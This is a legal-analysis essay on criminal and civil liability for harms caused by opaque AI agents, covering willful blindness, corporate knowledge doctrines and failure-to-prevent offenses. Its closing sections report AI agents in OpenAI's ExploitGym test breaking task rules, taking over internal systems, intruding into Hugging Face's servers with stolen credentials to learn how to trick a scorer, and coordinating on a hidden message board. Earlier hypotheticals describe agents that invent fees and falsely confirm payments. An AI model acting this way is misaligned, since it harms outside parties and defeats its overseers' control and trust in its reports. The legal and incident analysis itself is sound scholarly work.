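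A lack of information can also help commanders avoid responsibility for crimes by their subordinates. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) discusses the Blaškić case, in which the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected a "should have known" standard for superiors. Prosecutors had to show that information putting the superior on notice was actually available to him. An autonomous system that acts within seconds may produce no such information before it does harm.

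### What carries over to civilian deployers

A civilian deployer faces a similar choice when somebody complains. Suppose a customer tells a bank that its agent charged her an invented fee. The bank can search its records, find 900 similar cases and create a document that proves it knew. Or it can refund her and close the file. Sarch quotes the American judge Jed Rakoff, who asked whether senior bankers who saw growing evidence of mortgage fraud before the 2008 financial crisis failed to inquire because they did not want to know the answer.

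Even repeated warnings may not lead to a conviction. In 2014, US prosecutors charged FedEx with distributing drugs for illegal online pharmacies and conspiring to do so. They alleged that two federal agencies and Congress had told the company several times that this was illegal. According to Just Security, prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial without explaining why. The judge had reportedly doubted that they could prove FedEx knew of the illegal drugs and intended their illegal distribution. UPS, a competitor, had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations.

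But most civilian deployers gain less from ignorance than the colonel does. Their victims can often sue for negligence, and a deployer's failure to test may be the best evidence against it. Many ordinary crimes require only recklessness, which the complaint may help to prove. Many civilian courts also treat willful blindness as knowledge, whereas Article 30 does not mention it.

Testing is also easier for them. The colonel may have no access to the place where the driver died, while the bank can ask its agent about fees a thousand times in a morning. The bank also has a commercial reason to test, since customers who discover invented fees may leave. That reason disappears if the mistakes are profitable and customers rarely notice them.

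### A test that costs $200,000

Negligence law offers a rough way to decide when a deployer should investigate. Under a formula named after the American judge Learned Hand, failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the potential harm multiplied by its probability. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies this formula to companies that develop and deploy AI.

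Suppose a test costs $200,000 and has a 5 percent chance of finding a correctable fault that would otherwise cause $20 million of harm. On average, the test prevents $1 million of harm (0.05 × $20 million), five times its cost. If repairing the fault cost $3 million, the average benefit after repair costs would still be $850,000, so skipping the test looks negligent. If repairs are free, the test is worth its price when the chance of finding such a fault is above 1 percent.

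The 5 percent depends on the quality of the test as well as the agent. It could combine a 10 percent chance that the fault exists with a 50 percent chance that the test would reveal it if it did. Companies will seldom know either number precisely. Htin also warns of hindsight bias, since people who learn of an accident tend to assume that somebody must have failed to take a precaution.

The formula gives very different results for internal explanations and behavioral tests. Htin gives the example of AI that detects tumors from patterns no doctor can see. A doctor can't verify its findings by eye, so the cost of requiring this precaution is effectively infinite. The same is true of requiring a shop to explain every decision its refund agent makes. But the shop can test the agent in simulated conversations, and it can compare the cost of those tests with the harm they would prevent.

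A company may still save money by skipping a test that it ought to run, because the $20 million of harm falls mainly on other people. If the company expects to pay compensation for only a tenth of that harm, the $200,000 test saves it only $100,000 on average.

Skipping the test doesn't by itself make the company willfully blind, because every version of the doctrine also requires suspicion (Simons 2022). A 5 or 10 percent chance is far below the high probability that US courts require.

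Some scholars would accept a weaker suspicion. Husak and Callender describe three tourists who each agree to carry a suitcase, knowing that one contains drugs and the other two are empty. Husak and Callender argue that each tourist can be willfully ignorant even though he thinks his own suitcase is probably empty. Sarch thinks a 30 to 40 percent chance is clearly enough, and suggests that the threshold may depend on how much harm is at stake. Applying these arguments to a 5 percent chance would still be a considerable stretch.

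Now suppose engineers notice that the agent has twice sent customers' money to the wrong account. They tell the manager that the agent probably has a fault and that the test would very likely find it. She cancels the test because she doesn't want the results to exist if a customer sues. She suspects a specific fault, could check for it and deliberately avoids finding out, so a court could find her willfully blind to it. She would not be willfully blind if she had approved the test and forgotten to schedule it.

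The manager's defense would be better if the test were slow or unreliable. Husak and Callender think willfully ignorant people are those who ignore "reliable, quick, and ordinary" ways of learning the truth. A test that takes four months and misses half of all faults is neither quick nor reliable. Under the Singapore rule, she could also argue that the test would not have revealed the truth. She would have no such argument if an engineer could have confirmed the fault in ten minutes by checking the two transfers.

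The manager could be reckless without being willfully blind. If she knew of a 5 percent chance of $20 million in losses and skipped the test to improve her quarterly results, she consciously took a risk that was probably unjustified. A jury would still have to decide whether this was a gross deviation from proper conduct. It would be more likely to find that it was if the agent controlled infusion pumps and the possible harm was 20 deaths.

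### Changing the incentive

One response is to punish people more often for avoiding knowledge. Sarch would let courts treat some people as if they knew, even though their ignorance was not fully willful, such as those who repeatedly and recklessly fail to inform themselves. He would also treat some people as reckless even though they never became fully aware of a risk, if they had a motive for overlooking it.

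These rules would apply to a manager who cancels a test. They work less well against a company that arranges never to become suspicious, for example by deleting complaints before anybody reads them. They could also encourage executives to order useless tests just to show that they looked.

Requiring only recklessness more directly reduces the incentive not to test. The colonel who receives the report and orders no tests would gain little, since she has already learned of the risk from the report. A small incentive would remain, because a test that finds a specific fault makes awareness easier to prove. Lawmakers would also have to accept that more people could go to prison for taking risks they hoped would not materialize.

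Another response is to protect companies that test in good faith. According to Htin, Texas gives developers a safe harbor from liability if they follow a recognized framework for managing AI risks. This can reassure companies that fear their own test results, but the protection should depend on what they do with those results. Suppose a bank finds that its agent invents fees in 3 percent of conversations. If the bank fixes the problem and retests the agent, it would be unfair to use the original finding as proof of guilt. If it files the report away and changes nothing, protection would reward it for ignoring a fault it knew about.

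Lawmakers could go further and keep test results out of court altogether. Companies might then test more freely, but victims would lose some of their best evidence. A narrower rule could keep out only the results that led a company to fix the problem quickly.

Liability without fault would remove the financial advantage of ignorance. If the company in the example had to pay for all the harm its agent caused, whatever it knew, spending $200,000 on the test would save it an expected $1 million. It would run the test out of self-interest, and no court would have to decide what its managers suspected.

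Htin prefers negligence, arguing that strict liability could burden innovation and open-source development and is better suited to unchanging products than to systems that change after release. Strict liability also works only if victims sue and the company can pay. A start-up with $2 million in assets cannot lose more than that, so running the test would save it at most $100,000 on average. Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer that must cover the full $20 million has a reason to charge more for an untested agent.

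Strict liability is easier to defend for compensation than for prison sentences. A company that must pay for its agent's mistakes regardless of fault can include the expected cost in its prices. Imprisoning people regardless of fault would punish a manager who ran every sensible test as harshly as one who wouldn't spend an hour checking whether the agent's advice could put customers in the hospital.

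## Whose knowledge counts when the deployer is a company?

A manager who hears a warning and cancels the test is a fairly easy case, because the person who heard the warning also had the power to act on it. In a large company, one employee often hears the warning while another makes the decision.

Suppose a bookkeeping company builds an agent that pays its clients' bills. Ruth, who tests agents, finds that in nine of 100 trials the agent tells the client that a bounced payment went through. She records the result in a database and assumes that the agent is still a prototype. Colin, a product manager who has never opened the database, launches the agent for 4,000 clients. Some of them miss tax deadlines because they trusted a false confirmation.

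In this example, it is a crime to run a payment service knowing that it gives clients false confirmations, and a lesser crime to do so recklessly. Everyone at the company knew that its agent was opaque, but only Ruth had evidence of the danger that it would give false confirmations, and she didn't know it had been launched. Colin knew about the launch but not the danger. Neither of them committed either crime. Whether the company committed one depends on how a court decides what a company knows.

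### One employee is enough in the United States

American law makes a company responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) contrasts this broad rule with a narrower English one. An employee's knowledge and intent can make a company guilty even of crimes that require specific intent, according to the D.C. Circuit (2009), a federal appeals court, which cites a 1909 Supreme Court decision about a railroad.

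The employee does not have to be senior. If Colin had read Ruth's result and launched the agent anyway, the company would have known what he knew, even if its chief executive had never heard of Colin or Ruth. But the rule applies only if at least one employee has a guilty mind, and nobody at the bookkeeping company does.

### Adding up what employees know

Some courts have filled this gap by combining what different employees know. The best-known example is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, withdrew more than that in cash by handing a teller several checks, each for less than $10,000. The Bank of New England reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

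The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the total of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted McDonough and two head tellers.

On appeal, the bank argued that this instruction invited jurors to convict it for having a poor communications network. The First Circuit called the instruction "not only proper but necessary" because large companies divide knowledge among their staff. Under this approach, the bookkeeping company knew about both the false confirmations and the launch.

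That may still not be enough for a conviction. The bank's offense required a willful failure to report, and the judge treated willfulness separately from knowledge. Jurors had to find either that an employee willfully failed to file a report or that the bank showed "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. The judge told them to consider whether the bank had taught its employees the law, checked that they followed it and responded to warnings.

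Recklessness raises a similar problem for the bookkeeping company. Combining Ruth's knowledge with Colin's decision doesn't show that anyone consciously disregarded a risk. A prosecutor could look for indifference in how the company handled test results. If product managers normally read them and Colin missed one, the company was careless at most. If nobody outside the testing team had opened the database in two years, the prosecutor would have a much better argument.

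The evidence against the bank was also stronger than the collective knowledge theory required. A former teller testified that a head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately filed no report because he was "a good customer". Other employees speculated that McDonough was a bookie. If the jury believed this testimony, it could have convicted the bank based on Murphy's knowledge alone, although it acquitted Murphy herself of aiding the bank's offense. The case is therefore a weak guide to what would happen if every employee were innocent.

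### Resistance in Washington

The D.C. Circuit has been more skeptical. In the 2009 case, the federal government accused the big tobacco companies of a decades-long fraud about the dangers of smoking. The companies argued that the trial judge had found intent to defraud merely by comparing their public statements with everything their employees knew. The court said it was "dubious" of this theory, known as collective intent, but did not have to rule on it because the evidence showed that the executives themselves had known. In a 1971 television interview, for example, the president of Philip Morris denied that cigarettes endangered pregnant women or their babies, although his head of research had told him otherwise two years earlier.

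The court did not require proof that an executive had read a particular memo. If research repeatedly shows that smoking is addictive, internal memos acknowledge it, and the chief executive then publicly denies it, a court can infer that the executive intended to deceive. Such widespread knowledge is at least evidence of reckless disregard for the truth.

This helps a prosecutor when half the company has been talking about an agent's false confirmations, but not much when the only evidence is one database entry.

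A year later, the D.C. Circuit (2010) rejected collective knowledge outright under the False Claims Act, the civil statute on false bills to the government. A contractor called SAIC had promised to avoid conflicts of interest while advising the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactive materials, but it had business relationships with companies involved in such recycling. The trial judge told jurors to combine the knowledge of all SAIC's employees into "one collective pool of information". The jury found for the government, and the court tripled the damages and added penalties, for a judgment of about $6.5 million.

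The appeals court threw out that judgment. Under the instruction, the jury could have held SAIC liable even if no employee knew about both the government contract and the conflicting relationships, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts. The jury might therefore have held the company liable for mere negligence.

The court did not let companies benefit from keeping information from their employees. Congress had written "deliberate ignorance" and "reckless disregard" into the Act partly because it was worried about officers of large corporations who avoid learning what their subordinates do. A corporate structure that prevented a contractor from learning that its claims were false can be evidence of either mental state.

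Suppose the bookkeeping company bills a government agency for its services, and an executive has banned testers from sending bad results to product managers. The ban could help prove deliberate ignorance under the Act, though an ordinary failure to pass on a message would not.

The D.C. Circuit's approach better fits the usual meaning of knowledge and recklessness, because both describe what someone was actually aware of. But it can let a company escape liability through honest disorganization, which is likely to be common where testing and product teams rarely talk. The two courts do not flatly contradict each other, because the First Circuit was applying a criminal statute with no express rule on deliberate ignorance, and the jury in that case also had to find willfulness.

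### England's senior managers

English law used to attribute an offense to a company if the person who committed it represented the company's "directing mind and will". HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences* explains that Parliament relaxed this test for economic crimes from December 2023, so that a company could be liable for the acts of a senior manager. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extended the rule to all offenses across the UK on 29 June 2026. If a senior manager commits an offense while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the organization commits it too.

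A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in managing or organizing the whole or a substantial part of the organization's activities, or in deciding how others will do so. Their job title doesn't decide whether they qualify. Colin might qualify if the payment agent brings in most of the company's revenue, but probably not if it is one of 40 products. The law firm Travers Smith reports that, according to the government's explanatory notes, nobody has to have authorized the manager to commit a crime. The act only has to be of a type the manager was allowed to carry out, such as approving a launch.

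In the Law Commission's example of an AI system that writes to investors, a manager refuses to look at the trial results. If she is a senior manager and a court finds that she recklessly let false statements go out, the new rule makes her company guilty as well. Hargreaves (2026) points out in *Section 250* that the company cannot defend itself by showing that it had reasonable procedures for preventing such offenses.

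But section 250 requires one senior manager to commit the whole offense, so prosecutors cannot combine what several people know. The rule is therefore harsher on a small company whose owner reads every test result than on a large one where bad news rarely reaches senior managers.

The table shows how the main rules would apply to the more serious crime in the bookkeeping example.

| What happened | US rule based on one employee | Collective knowledge | Section 250 |
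|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth knew the danger and Colin knew the plan | Not guilty | Knowledge established | Not guilty |
| Colin read the test result and launched anyway | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty only if Colin is a senior manager |
| The chief operating officer read the result and approved the launch | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| An executive banned testers from sharing results | Guilty only if the executive strongly suspected this kind of fault | Knowledge established | Guilty only if a senior manager's refusal to ask shows that they knew |

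Other countries have moved further from the search for one guilty person. According to Slabe, Canada has widened whose conduct counts as the company's (in sections 22.1 and 22.2 of its Criminal Code), and Australia has experimented with basing fault on a company's culture. A culture test could suit the bookkeeping example. A prosecutor might show that testers who delayed a launch lost their bonuses, so people like Ruth learned to file their results quietly. But culture is vague, and evidence that a company generally valued speed over safety doesn't show that anyone there suspected false payment confirmations.

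### The programmer's mind in *Quoine*

All these rules depend on the knowledge of people who worked for the company when the harm occurred. An automated system may cause harm without anyone knowing what it is doing at the time. The Singapore Court of Appeal dealt with this problem in a contract dispute, *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using its own software. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. Buy and sell orders dwindled. Quoine's system then calculated that two customers might not be able to repay their loans, and automatically bought Ether for them at the best price on offer.

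B2C2's director Maxime Boonen had programmed its software to fall back on a price of ten Bitcoin per Ether if there were too few orders to calculate a normal one. The market price was about 0.04 Bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 Ether for 3,092 Bitcoin. At the market price, it would have received about 12. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because its customers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 knew it. The court decided that the mistake did not invalidate the contracts, because it was about how the platform would work and not about the contracts' terms. The court also considered what B2C2 knew, though nobody there was aware of the trades when the software made them. The majority held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from when he wrote the program until the contracts were formed.

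The judges asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept such a price, and whether he had set it to exploit such a mistake. They found that he had not. He thought trades at that price were unlikely, and had chosen it mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. B2C2 won its contract claim.

The court was willing to accept fairly general knowledge. "Programmers are not expected to be prophets," it wrote, so Boonen did not have to foresee the password problem. It would have been enough for him to anticipate that type of mistake and design the software to profit from it. The court said it would also count knowledge acquired later. If Boonen had noticed the fault and left the software running to take advantage of it, B2C2 could not have relied on his innocence at the time he wrote the code.

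The focus on the programmer made sense because the software was deterministic, which the court defined as always producing the same output from the same input. SCL's *Explainable machine learning* recounts that the trial judge described such programs as machines with "no mind of their own". Boonen chose the price of ten Bitcoin, so it was reasonable to ask why he chose it.

No one makes a comparable choice for an opaque agent. The engineers who trained the model behind a trading agent may never have heard of Ether, and the company that deploys the agent may have told it only to make a profit. If the agent asks for ten Bitcoin, no programmer has a reason for that price. Turning off the randomness in the model's output would not solve the problem, because a predictable price can still be one that no person chose. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*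 raises the question of whose mental state should count in such cases, which the reasoning in *Quoine* leaves open.

The court's point about later knowledge is easier to apply to agents. Whoever runs the agent can learn what it is doing from its logs or from a complaint, even if nobody could have predicted its behavior. *Quoine* is less helpful when knowledge is split between people, as it is between Ruth and Colin. Boonen was a director who had written almost all the software himself, so the court did not have to combine his knowledge with anybody else's.

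### Treating the agent as an employee

Slabe describes a proposal by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis to count an AI system's conduct as the firm's conduct if the firm controls the system and benefits from what it does. Instead of looking for a human intermediary, a court would treat the system much like an employee and apply the existing American rules on corporate liability.

This supplies the company's act but not its guilty mind, which Diamantis would let courts infer from a pattern of harmful conduct. Suppose the payment agent sent 360 false confirmations, all after a payment had bounced and usually just before a client was due to renew its contract. A court could infer the company's knowledge or intent from that pattern without asking what Ruth or Colin thought.

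Slabe objects that such a pattern may be hard to prove, citing the evaluator METR on how complex and expensive it is to investigate an AI system's behavior. One reply is that courts already infer what people were thinking from circumstantial evidence, and an agent's logs can be far more complete than the evidence about a human employee. This is a good answer for frequent, similar harms, but it doesn't work for a single disaster, which leaves no pattern.

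It is also unclear what the pattern would prove. If the company carried on after clients complained about the first 50 false confirmations, the next 310 would reveal a lot about the company, but if all 360 went out in one afternoon, they would mainly show how the agent behaves.

Slabe also objects that this approach ignores precautions. A company that tested its agent for a year would be as guilty as one that never tested it, if the agents did the same thing. A defender could answer that American law already treats companies this way when a human employee commits a crime. But a company can ask an employee whether he understands the rules and hold him responsible if he breaks them. With an opaque agent, a careful company differs from a careless one mainly in how it tests the agent and limits what it can do, so a rule that ignores those precautions is harder to justify.

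### An offense of failing to prevent harm

Slabe, a former lawyer and policy advisor in Australia, prefers a new offense, which he proposed in August 2026 after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Prosecutors would have to prove that a company developed and deployed an AI system, even if only for internal use, and that the system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm.

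The law firm Watson Farley & Williams describes the British legal model. Parliament created an offense of failing to prevent bribery in 2010, and section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 added one of failing to prevent fraud. Under section 199, prosecutors must show that someone associated with a large organization committed fraud intending to benefit it. The organization is then guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures for preventing fraud.

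Section 199 depends on a fraud, so somebody must have had a guilty mind. Slabe's offense replaces the fraud with harm, and prosecutors would not have to prove anyone's mental state. He calls it a negligence offense in substance, with the burden of proof reversed.

For the bookkeeping company, it would no longer matter that Ruth and Colin each knew only some of the facts. Their failure to communicate, which makes it so hard to prove what the company knew, would be evidence that its precautions were inadequate. The company would also gain less from ignorance, since it would need test results to defend itself.

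The obvious objection to the reversed burden is that a company could take reasonable care and still be convicted because it could not prove that it had. Slabe answers that the burden should fall on whoever has the evidence, and a company knows far more about its own safeguards than a prosecutor does. This answer works better for opaque agents than it may seem to. The company would have to show what it tested, what powers it gave the agent and how it responded to problems, all of which it can document. It would not have to explain why its agent lied about payments. The weak point is the standard of "reasonable" care, because there is little agreement yet on how much testing is enough, and jurors who have just heard about a disaster may think that no amount of testing would have been enough.

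Others would ask why a company should have any defense if its activity is so dangerous. Slabe is sympathetic to strict liability for compensation, but thinks a conviction loses its moral force if the company did everything right.

His wording would also seem to exclude a shop that rents an agent and ignores its mistakes, because it covers companies that "developed and deployed" a system. Lawmakers could extend the offense to such deployers, but they would then have to decide what precautions to expect from a firm that cannot see inside the model or control its training.

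Slabe argues that the idea has precedent in American law, because Congress has made it a crime to willfully fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 over such a failure. But that offense requires willfulness and the one he proposes does not, so the precedent supports punishing bad safeguards more than it supports dropping the mental-state requirement. He acknowledges that offenses of this kind rarely lead to convictions, and says the main purpose is to change how companies behave.

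### Officers who did not know

The company and its shareholders bear the cost of a fine, and executives may regard it as a business expense. Prosecutors can charge an executive who was personally reckless or knew about the danger, but they cannot convict her by adding her colleagues' knowledge to her own. Even in the Bank of New England case, the court attributed the employees' combined knowledge only to the bank.

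American law has an exception for some regulatory crimes. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975), two food and drug cases, the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of senior officers for what their employees had done. Slabe explains that an officer can be convicted without having taken part in the violation or known about it. An officer can escape conviction by showing he was powerless to prevent it.

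This doctrine almost removes the mental-state requirement and makes the officer's authority the central issue. If it applied to payment agents, the bookkeeping company's chief executive could be guilty without having heard of Ruth's test, because she could have required product managers to read test results before a launch. She could hardly claim to be powerless because nobody could explain the agent, since she could have delayed its release or made it wait for the bank to confirm each payment.

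The objection to the doctrine is that she may have done nothing most people would call criminal. Defenders can reply that people who run a dangerous business are in the best position to prevent harm, and that a rule based on knowledge rewards executives who avoid learning bad news. That reply is persuasive when the penalty is modest. According to Slabe, the Supreme Court has largely confined criminal liability without fault to regulatory offenses with modest penalties, and presumes that prosecutors must prove fault when the punishment and stigma are severe. *Dotterweich* and *Park* therefore do not make executives liable for fraud or computer crimes they knew nothing about. Congress would have to create a regulatory offense for AI agents before the doctrine could apply to executives who deploy them.

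Lawmakers can impose much heavier penalties for negligence. Slabe led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offenses in Australia, under which an officer can face up to 25 years in prison if negligence causes a worker's death. Prosecutors still have to prove negligence, so an officer who took proper care has a defense without having to show they were powerless.

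## What could be charged over the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The published facts support a serious argument that OpenAI was reckless. But the main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has no offense that clearly fits a company whose agents hack somebody else against the company's wishes. The Act's offense of recklessly damaging a computer also requires intentional access, and no published evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's computers.

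OpenAI both developed and deployed the agents. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that it had intentionally left off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

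The attack did not even help the agents cheat on the test. METR and Redwood Research, which studied the incident at OpenAI's request, found that the agents could already get the test's answers without solving the problems. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. But OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for the cheating they were trying to hide.

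### What OpenAI knew and when

The table follows the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet, against the rules of their tasks | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access |
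| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of an internal system | A security alert led staff to the ExploitGym agents, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the same system until it failed | Staff discovered the takeover on July 5 and rebuilt the system; hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 8–13 | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody knew about the intrusion |
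| July 16–17 | Continued to target OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face announced a breach, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–21 | Gained control of more of OpenAI's systems | An alert on July 19 led staff to the agents; they found the link to Hugging Face on July 20, and OpenAI disclosed it the next day |

By July 7, people at OpenAI knew much more about their agents than that nobody could interpret them. Some had seen agents reach the internet without permission, and others had found that agents in this test had seized a system they were not supposed to attack. But the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not understand the significance of the message board, so a prosecutor might have to combine what different employees knew, which not every court allows.

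OpenAI's investigation also found that in May, during unrelated work, agents had used other people's Hugging Face credentials. It is unclear whether the team that noticed the internet access also saw this. If it did, OpenAI had a warning about something very close to the later harm.

OpenAI concluded in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a shorter statement published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should" have. The second wording is closer to an admission of negligence, but neither is an admission that anyone consciously ignored a danger.

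The public account of the early warnings comes mainly from OpenAI, because METR and Redwood Research reviewed only the events of July 7 to 13. Forlini also notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents. Those instructions would help OpenAI's defense if they told the agents to stay inside the test, but would hurt it if they told the agents to succeed by any means.

### What the ExploitGym paper had recorded

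*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), published in May, had reported results from the same test, and two of its co-authors worked at OpenAI. In each of the 898 tasks, an agent receives a known flaw in real software and must build an attack that uses it. The agent proves the attack works by retrieving a hidden code called a flag.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 retrieved 210 flags, but only 120 counted as successes. In the other 90 cases, it had used a flaw other than the one assigned. Agents that did this had usually come across a more useful flaw nearby. Less often, they concluded that the assigned flaw was unusable and searched for new ones.

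The paper therefore did record agents leaving their assigned targets, but only to attack the test's own software in another way. It records no attack on an outside computer. The software developer Laurie Voss goes too far when he argues that the paper predicted "exactly this behavior" (Voss (2026), in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*), because evidence that agents ignore instructions within a test does not show that they will attack computers outside it.

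Two details in the paper are more useful to a prosecutor. Wang and colleagues restricted the agents' internet access partly to stop them from searching for answers, so they had thought about online cheating. They also warned that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of those the agents discussed on their message board.

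Voss also points out that the paper includes results for GPT-5.5 taking the test with OpenAI's normal safety filters on. The filters blocked it before it took any action in 88.2 percent of cases, and it made no progress toward an attack in the rest. OpenAI therefore had a safeguard that would probably have prevented the intrusion. But the filters also prevent an agent from doing the test, so OpenAI could not have measured what it wanted to with them on.

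### Damage to a protected computer

Section 1030(a)(5) of the statute contains three offenses, (A), (B) and (C), and several of their elements look easy to prove. Hugging Face's servers are protected computers, and it had not authorized the agents to enter them. *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021), a set of notes on the statute, summarizes "damage" as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, programs, systems or information. Copying a file may not impair it, but the agents also ran their own code on the servers, and Hugging Face had to rebuild some machines. "Loss" includes the cost of responding to an incident.

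The mental elements are much harder to prove:

- (A), transmitting code that damages a computer, does not require access, but somebody must have wanted the damage. Even the agents may not have been aiming for that. A Hugging Face employee who worked on its analysis of the attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", Fortune (2026) reports.
- (B) requires intentional access without authorization, and recklessness about the damage.
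- (C) requires the same intentional access, along with damage and loss, but no particular mental state toward either.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, that (B) could apply to OpenAI. In their view, a prosecutor could say that OpenAI recklessly disregarded a known risk by running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards disabled and a restricted connection to the outside world.

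This argument covers only half of the offense. Recklessness in (B) concerns the damage, but the access must be intentional, and Cohen and colleagues do not identify anyone at OpenAI who intended it. If prosecutors could prove intentional access, they could convict under (C) without proving recklessness. Proving recklessness would only raise the maximum sentence.

A company that recklessly deploys its agents therefore commits none of these offenses, because it does not intend the damage, as (A) requires, or the access, as (B) and (C) require.

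Other charges raise similar difficulties. Section 1030(a)(2), which makes it a crime to obtain information from a protected computer, doesn't require proof of damage, but the access must again be intentional. Above the Law's *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* raises the possibility of identity theft charges because the agents used stolen credentials. For those offenses, the defendant must have knowingly used somebody else's identification, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have known about the credentials during the attack.

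### Whose intention?

OpenAI's staff intended the agents to break into computers that were part of the test, which OpenAI had authorized them to attack. Criminal law sometimes transfers intent from one victim to another, so a man who shoots at his rival and kills a bystander is still guilty of murder. OpenAI is more like a man who fires at a paper target on a licensed range and hits a hiker beyond the fence. He may have been reckless, but he had no criminal intent that a court could transfer.

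Above the Law looks for intent in the models, which it says were trying to get into Hugging Face's systems "on purpose". Some of the models' written reasoning supports this. One agent wrote that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized", and others declined to take part. But prosecutors can charge only a person or an organization, and US courts have no established rule for treating an AI agent's purpose as its deployer's.

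According to Voss, the law professor Gabriel Weil thinks the rule that makes companies liable for what their employees do on the job does not cover AI models, because they are not employees. Weil uses the example of a nightclub, which is liable if its bouncer handles customers too roughly but not if he leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents resemble the rough bouncer, because they pursued the goal OpenAI had given them, using methods it had forbidden. The comparison would help a prosecutor only if a court first agreed to treat agents like employees.

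A civil case has begun to settle who "accesses" a computer when an AI agent acts for a user. Perplexity offers its customers an agent that can use Amazon's website for them, and Amazon sued to stop it. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed because the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Ropes & Gray (2026) adds that the answer may depend on whether the user's device or the AI communicates with the other company's servers.

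OpenAI set the tasks and ran the agents in its own research environment, so it has no separate user to blame. This strengthens the argument that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers, but not that it did so intentionally, because nobody had asked the agents to go there. Perplexity's users, by contrast, had asked its agent to go to Amazon.

### Could willful blindness supply the intention?

Willful blindness probably cannot fill this gap, because it substitutes for knowledge and the statute requires intent. The original 1984 law punished people who "knowingly" accessed a computer without authorization. Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986, and a Senate committee explained that it wanted to exclude mistaken, inadvertent and careless access.

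The doctrine could still help prove that a defendant knew the access was unauthorized. Suppose a manager tells an agent to log in to a supplier's server and download its price list. She strongly suspects her company has no permission, and she avoids asking the supplier. She clearly intends the access, and a court could find her willfully blind to the lack of permission.

The doctrine does not fit OpenAI's staff well in any case. It applies to existing facts, and on July 7 the intrusion was only a future possibility. By July 11 it was a fact, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have suspected it. The decision of June 27 looks bad in hindsight, but the staff had misjudged the alert after investigating it, rather than refusing to look.

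The case would be much stronger if an engineer had noticed on July 12 that the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems and had left them running to see how far they would get. A jury could then infer that the engineer intended the access that followed, and prosecutors would not need to rely on willful blindness.

### The Morris worm

The closest precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He wanted to expose weak security and tried to keep the program from overloading computers. But he underestimated how often it would copy itself, and computers at universities and military sites crashed or stopped working.

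Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the damage. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that the statute, as then written, required intent only for the access, and it upheld his conviction.

Cohen and colleagues use this case to show that a person can be guilty when his program causes damage without further direction from him. They are right, but Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI tried to keep its agents away from them. A company's case would be closer to Morris's if it told an agent to get the answers from any server the agent could break into, even if the company never named a victim and hoped nothing would crash.

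Their other precedent has the same limitation. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a federal court in Georgia allowed a lawsuit over a remote software update that unintentionally damaged a car's system. Porsche meant to send the update to its customers' cars, so the access was deliberate.

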